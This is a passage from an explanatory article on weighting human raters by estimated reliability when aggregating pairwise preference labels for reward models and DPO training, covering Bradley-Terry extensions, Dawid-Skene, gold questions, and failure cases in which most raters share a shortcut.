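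Some pairs are also harder than others. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes an extension called GLAD, in which the chance of a correct label is 1 / (1 + exp(−ability × easiness)). This has the same form as the Bradley-Terry formula, with the rater's ability in place of b and the item's easiness in place of the margin.

### Putting reliability into the Bradley-Terry model

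Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, estimated the scores and the raters' reliability together. In their model, a rater with reliability h picks A with this probability:

P(rater picks A) = h·s(d) + (1 − h)·s(−d)

Here d is A's score minus B's, and s is the logistic function, s(d) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)). When h is 1, this is the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. When h is 0.5, the rater picks A half the time whatever the scores are, so the rater's choices don't affect the estimated scores. When h is 0, the rater reliably reports the opposite of the truth, and the model reverses the choices. Christiano and colleagues' allowance for a 10% chance of a random answer is equivalent to setting h to 0.95 for every rater.

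A common alternative, according to the statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), is to give each rater a separate b. The two models differ most on easy pairs. A rater with h = 0.8 picks the better answer 64% of the time when the margin is 1 and 79% when it is 4. A rater with b = 0.57 is also right 64% of the time at a margin of 1, but 91% at a margin of 4. The h model therefore suits raters who sometimes click without reading, while the b model suits those who read everything but miss small differences.

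The value b measures how closely a rater's choices follow the scores. Choices alone can't determine b when every rater has the same value, but they can show that one rater's b is twice another's. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) fixes the overall scale by standardising the scores, then estimates a b between −1 and 1 for each rater. It reports better results than earlier methods on both simulated and real data, especially when many raters answer at random.

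Chen and colleagues also tested their model on real people. They asked 624 people in the United States and Canada which of two passages was harder to read, and collected 12,728 comparisons of 491 documents with known school grade levels. The ordinary Bradley-Terry model put 68.2% of document pairs in the right order. Estimating h for each rater raised this to 69.8%, and a version with a separate noise level for each rater, which is close to a separate b, reached 68.6%. Weighting can't help much when most raters are good, and about half of these raters were perfect by the model's estimates.

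Reliability estimates can also help decide which rater gets the next comparison. By choosing raters and pairs together, Chen and colleagues reached 90% of their best accuracy for 3% of the labelling cost. Their best accuracy was 70%, so this amounts to 63%, only 13 percentage points better than guessing.

### Reliability weights in preference training

In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) applied Dawid and Skene's procedure to real preference comparisons and trained language models on the results. They used only the helpfulness judgments from two datasets. MultiPref has 10,461 pairs, 227 raters and four judgments of each pair, and the other dataset has 11,824 pairs from HelpSteer2 with up to six judgments each.

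They reduced each judgment to A, B or a tie, and estimated how often each rater gave each label for each possible true label. They then dropped every pair whose most probable true label was a tie. A rater's reliability score is the average chance of being right across the three true labels, which penalises raters who never declare a tie. Such a rater who always identifies the better answer scores 1, 1 and 0, an average of 0.67, barely above the MultiPref raters' mean of 0.65.

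Each remaining pair gets a weight based on how well its raters agree:

H = −P log₂ P − (1 − P) log₂ (1 − P)

w = (1 + tanh(1 − H)) / 2

Among raters who didn't choose a tie, P is the share of total reliability held by those who chose one of the two answers. H measures disagreement and runs from 0 for a unanimous vote to 1 for an even split. The table shows the weights for four equally reliable raters.

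| Votes | H | Weight w |
|---|---|---|
| 4 to 0 | 0 | 0.88 |
| 3 to 1 | 0.81 | 0.59 |
| 2 to 2 | 1 | 0.50 |

The weights multiply the loss in DPO, the method without a separate reward model:

loss = −w ln s(λ(g₁ − g₂))

Here g₁ is how much training has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer, g₂ is the same quantity for the rejected answer, and λ is the strength of the penalty for differing from the original model. A larger w makes the model learn more from a pair. Under this formula, an evenly split pair still counts 57% as much as a unanimous one.

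The researchers trained Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B and tested them on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. In both benchmarks, another language model judges each answer against one from an older GPT-4 model, and the win rate is how often the trained model's answer is preferred. The table gives the win rates before preference training, after ordinary DPO and after the weighted version. The AlpacaEval figures are corrected for answer length.

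| Model and data | AlpacaEval 2: before, DPO, weighted | Arena-Hard: before, DPO, weighted |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, MultiPref | 30.3%, 35.6%, 38.3% | 36.9%, 43.7%, 46.6% |
| Qwen, MultiPref | 49.1%, 50.8%, 52.0% | 74.4%, 78.2%, 77.1% |
| Llama, HelpSteer2 | 30.3%, 28.8%, 31.8% | 36.9%, 35.0%, 36.7% |
| Qwen, HelpSteer2 | 49.1%, 44.3%, 46.4% | 74.4%, 74.8%, 76.9% |

The gains over DPO are mostly between one and three points. Huang and colleagues also tested two methods related to DPO. Across all 12 combinations of method, model and data, their approach improved the AlpacaEval score every time and the Arena-Hard score ten times. The largest gain was for a method called SimPO, which had performed very badly on HelpSteer2. Their approach raised Llama's Arena-Hard score there from 6.1% to 26.1%, still well below the 36.9% it had before any preference training.

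Most of the improvement seems to come from the relabelling rather than the weights. With Llama on MultiPref, removing the weights but keeping the new labels lowered the scores by only about one point. The relabelling raised the number of ties from 1,284 to 3,037, so the weighted version trained on 19% fewer pairs than DPO. Having fewer pairs explains why training was about 19% faster, a speedup the paper attributes partly to cleaner data.

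It is therefore unclear whether the gain came from knowing which raters were reliable or just from leaving out pairs that raters disagreed on. When Huang and colleagues instead removed judgments that raters had marked as unsure, they got about half of the Arena-Hard gain, but this removed only 4% of the judgments. A fairer comparison would use a simple vote count to drop as many pairs as the reliability-based method did.

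The exact size of the gain is uncertain too. The paper lists a single random seed, and changing how steeply the weights rise with agreement moved Llama's AlpacaEval score between 36.1% and 39.1% with no steady trend. The highest score came from a setting that weights a unanimous pair only 1.3 times as much as an evenly split one.

HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its raters, so the researchers treated everyone listed first for a pair as one rater, everyone listed second as another, and so on. They found consistent differences between these positions, but each position may combine many people's ratings. Only the MultiPref results test weighting real individuals. Neither benchmark is designed to measure whether the weighted model learned to make fewer factual errors.

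### A different reliability for every choice

Horter and colleagues vary b from one choice to the next instead of from one rater to the next. For each comparison, a language model acting as a judge estimates the probability D that the rater's choice reflects a cognitive bias. They then set:

b = s(k(θ − D))

The value of b falls from near 1 for choices that look unbiased to near 0 for choices that look biased. The threshold θ sets how likely a bias must be before b falls sharply, and k sets how sharply it falls.

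As shown earlier, a reward model cannot prefer the answer that most raters rejected if every vote has the same positive b. Here it can, because b depends on which answer the rater chose. Suppose three raters pick the biased answer and one picks the correct one. With b fixed at 1, the biased answer leads by 1.1 points. If b is 0.1 for the three biased choices and 0.9 for the correct one, the correct answer leads by about 1.7 points.

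The main test used generated labels instead of human ones. The researchers took questions designed to expose 29 cognitive biases, paired a correct answer with a biased one, and set how often the labels favoured the biased answer. They trained reward models on these labels, used them to train language models, and measured how often the language models answered new questions correctly. Before this training, the language model was right 42.4% of the time.

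| Biased labels for each unbiased one | Correct answers, b fixed at 1 | Correct answers, b set by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

The drop to 1.8% shows how systematic error can turn a majority for the wrong answer into near-certainty. Other fixed values of b did no better, and neither did random ones.

However, much of the information about which answers were correct came from the judge. Accuracy was over 80 points higher than with a fixed b for the 21 biases that the judge recognised more than 85% of the time, but at most one point higher for the four that it recognised less than 55% of the time. The researchers also gave the judge 20 labelled examples of each bias, used them to reverse its verdicts where it was usually wrong, and chose k and θ using questions with known answers. Training on the judge's verdicts without any human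 labels might have worked about as well.

Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism in letting a language model overrule what people said they preferred. Overruling them is easier to defend for a probability puzzle with one right answer than for a choice between two styles of advice. But their approach has an important advantage over weighting raters by agreement, because a biased choice doesn't gain weight when many people make it.

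### When most raters take the same shortcut

*A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023) calls Dawid and Skene's method "a popularity contest for labels". As an example of how the method can go wrong, suppose 100 raters judge every pair, and the longer answer is better in half of the pairs. Sixty raters always pick the longer answer, while the other 40 read carefully and pick the better one 90% of the time.

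The longer answer wins every majority vote, so the 60 raters who always choose it agree with the majority on every pair and appear perfectly reliable. The careful raters agree with the majority on only half the pairs, as random guessers would, so they get a weight of zero.

| Votes for the longer answer | When it is better | When it is worse |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 96% | 64% |
| Estimated weights | 100% | 100% |

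With equal weights, the longer answer always wins, but a reward model could still learn that it wins by a much smaller margin when it is the worse answer. The estimated weights remove that information. A company that looked at the reliability scores might even dismiss its 40 best raters.

When only 40 people take the shortcut, the same procedure works extremely well. The careful raters win every vote, and the others' weights drop to zero. The result reverses when about 44% of raters take the shortcut, or, by a rough calculation, about 35% if the company tries several starting points and keeps the solution that best fits the labels. The shortcut-takers agree with each other on every pair, while the careful raters do so on only 82%. A model that assumes raters make mistakes independently will treat this perfect agreement as evidence of greater accuracy.

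When raters share an error, hiring more of them wouldn't help, and a more sophisticated way of combining their votes might not either. *An Adaptive Method for Weak Supervision with Drifting Data* (2023) cites a result showing that if there is no limit on how labellers' errors can depend on each other, no method can guarantee better labels than those of the most accurate labeller.

Gold questions, whose answers are already known, are the most direct remedy. In the example with 60 shortcut-takers, there are two stable solutions, one that gives more weight to the careful raters and one that gives more weight to the shortcut-takers. The procedure tends to stay with whichever it starts near, and a few gold questions can start it near the first. Chen and colleagues showed this with 100 simulated raters and 4,000 comparisons of 100 items. The table gives the share of item pairs each method ordered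 correctly.

| Raters' average accuracy | Ordinary Bradley-Terry | With h, assuming everyone is reliable at first | With h, starting from five gold pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 91% | 88% | 90% | 90% |
| 67% | 80% | 87% | 87% |
| 50% | 54% | 85% | 85% |
| 33% | 17% | 11% | 90% |
| 17% | 14% | 12% | 88% |

When most raters were usually wrong, estimating reliability without gold pairs made the results slightly worse. Five gold pairs per rater were enough to turn an almost backwards ranking into a good one.

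Real raters would be harder to correct. The simulated raters were wrong at the same rate on every pair, so the model could reverse their choices. Someone who always picks the longer answer is right whenever the longer answer is better, and reversing their choices would only produce a preference for short answers. Well-balanced gold questions would still show that this person's choices deserve little weight.

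Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, found a similar tipping point with simulated raters of the kind used to train robots. Reversing all the rewards and every rater's reliability together leaves the predicted choices unchanged, so it's impossible to tell from the labels which version is right. Their method found the right version in all 200 runs with three reliable raters and one contrary rater, who tended to prefer the worse option, but never found it with one reliable rater and three contrary ones. Raters who guessed were much less of a problem, because they don't agree on a rival answer. Among ten raters, the method succeeded about 99% of the time as long as reliable raters outnumbered contrary ones.

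Another remedy is to model the shortcut directly. Shejole and colleagues describe Factor-BT, a 2019 model in which a rater sometimes judges the items and sometimes follows irrelevant features, such as their position on the screen. The model estimates how much each rater relies on those features. A company could include length among them, but Factor-BT assumes that these features are unrelated to quality, which is a safe assumption for screen position but not for length.

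### One label for each comparison

Dawid and Skene's procedure compares people who judged the same items, so it has no agreement to measure when each comparison has only one label. Companies usually collect one label per comparison, and Huang and colleagues say that very few public datasets have several.

It isn't always necessary for several raters to judge the same pair. In Chen and colleagues' simulation, 4,000 labels put 95.5% of item pairs in the right order when each label was for a different pair, compared with 89.3% when ten raters judged each of 400 pairs. This worked because there were only 100 items, so each appeared in about 80 comparisons and had a well-measured score, whereas a chatbot's answer may appear in only one.

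When raters don't judge the same pairs, each rater's choices can instead be checked against a reward model's predictions of which answer should win. In Hosseini and colleagues' synthetic tests, the raters judged separate sets of pairs, and the method still sorted the raters correctly. But the true reward in those tests depended on only 16 unknown numbers, and the model being trained had exactly the right form. A reward model trained on ordinary chat is much less accurate.

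Suppose the reward model is right 70% of the time, and its mistakes are independent of the raters'. A rater who is right 90% of the time will agree with it on 66% of pairs, and a rater who is right 60% of the time will agree with it on 54%. Determining which kind a rater is, with a 5% risk of misclassifying either kind, takes about 180 labels from that rater. If the correct answers were known, it would take about 20.

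*RE-PO* (2025) uses the language model's own predictions to estimate how reliable each rater is. If the model strongly disagrees with a label, the method treats the label as probably wrong and trains towards the opposite choice. The paper proves that this can recover each rater's true reliability under ideal assumptions, but warns that it may fail if the model starts out badly misaligned. A milder problem could be more common. If the model already favours confident wording, the method will overestimate the reliability of raters who share that preference and underestimate the reliability of those who catch confidently worded errors.

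A company could get some overlap fairly cheaply by giving every rater the same small set of pairs, but it would still need enough labels from each person. MultiPref's raters made an average of 184 judgments, but Huang and colleagues found that the lowest reliability scores belonged mostly to people who had made very few. Even when the correct answers are known, a 75% accuracy estimated from ten labels has a standard error of 14 percentage points. The Stan manual sensibly suggests pulling each rater's estimate towards the group's, so that people with few labels get roughly average weights until there is more evidence about them.

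### Raters with different knowledge or values

Giving each rater a single weight also assumes that they are equally good at everything. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) gives a theoretical example in which half of the raters know one subject, such as medicine, and the other half know another, such as law. In that case, weighting raters by one overall reliability can be worse than not weighting them at all. As the number of raters and items grows, the error of a majority vote shrinks exponentially, while the error of Dawid and Skene's method shrinks much more slowly. A company could estimate a separate reliability for each subject, but each estimate would be based on fewer labels.

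Raters with unusual values can receive a lower weight without making any mistakes. Suppose a fifth of all pairs turn on tone, and one rater prefers blunt answers while nearly everyone else prefers gentle ones. This rater matches the consensus on only 10% of the pairs about tone, but on 90% of the other pairs, like everyone else. The rater's overall agreement falls from 90% to 74%, and their weight falls from 2.20 to 1.05. Because the lower weight applies to every pair, the rater also loses about half their influence on questions unrelated to tone, such as those about drug doses.

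If the choice depended on tone in four fifths of the pairs, the rater would agree with the consensus only 26% of the time and the weight would be −1.05. A method that allows negative weights would count each of the rater's votes as evidence for the opposite choice.

One response to differing preferences is to train separate reward models for different groups, and *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) notes that evidence of such differences has already led researchers towards personalised and group-aware models. Ghafouri and colleagues would reserve these models for real differences in values. But grouping people by their choices could put everyone who takes the same shortcut in one group and give them a reward model that treats the shortcut as a value.

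It may be safer to estimate raters' reliability only from pairs with a checkable answer, and to apply the weights only to such pairs. On matters of taste, every rater's vote could count equally. This would be harder to apply when a response involves both facts and taste, such as a kind, reassuring reply that gives the wrong medication dose.
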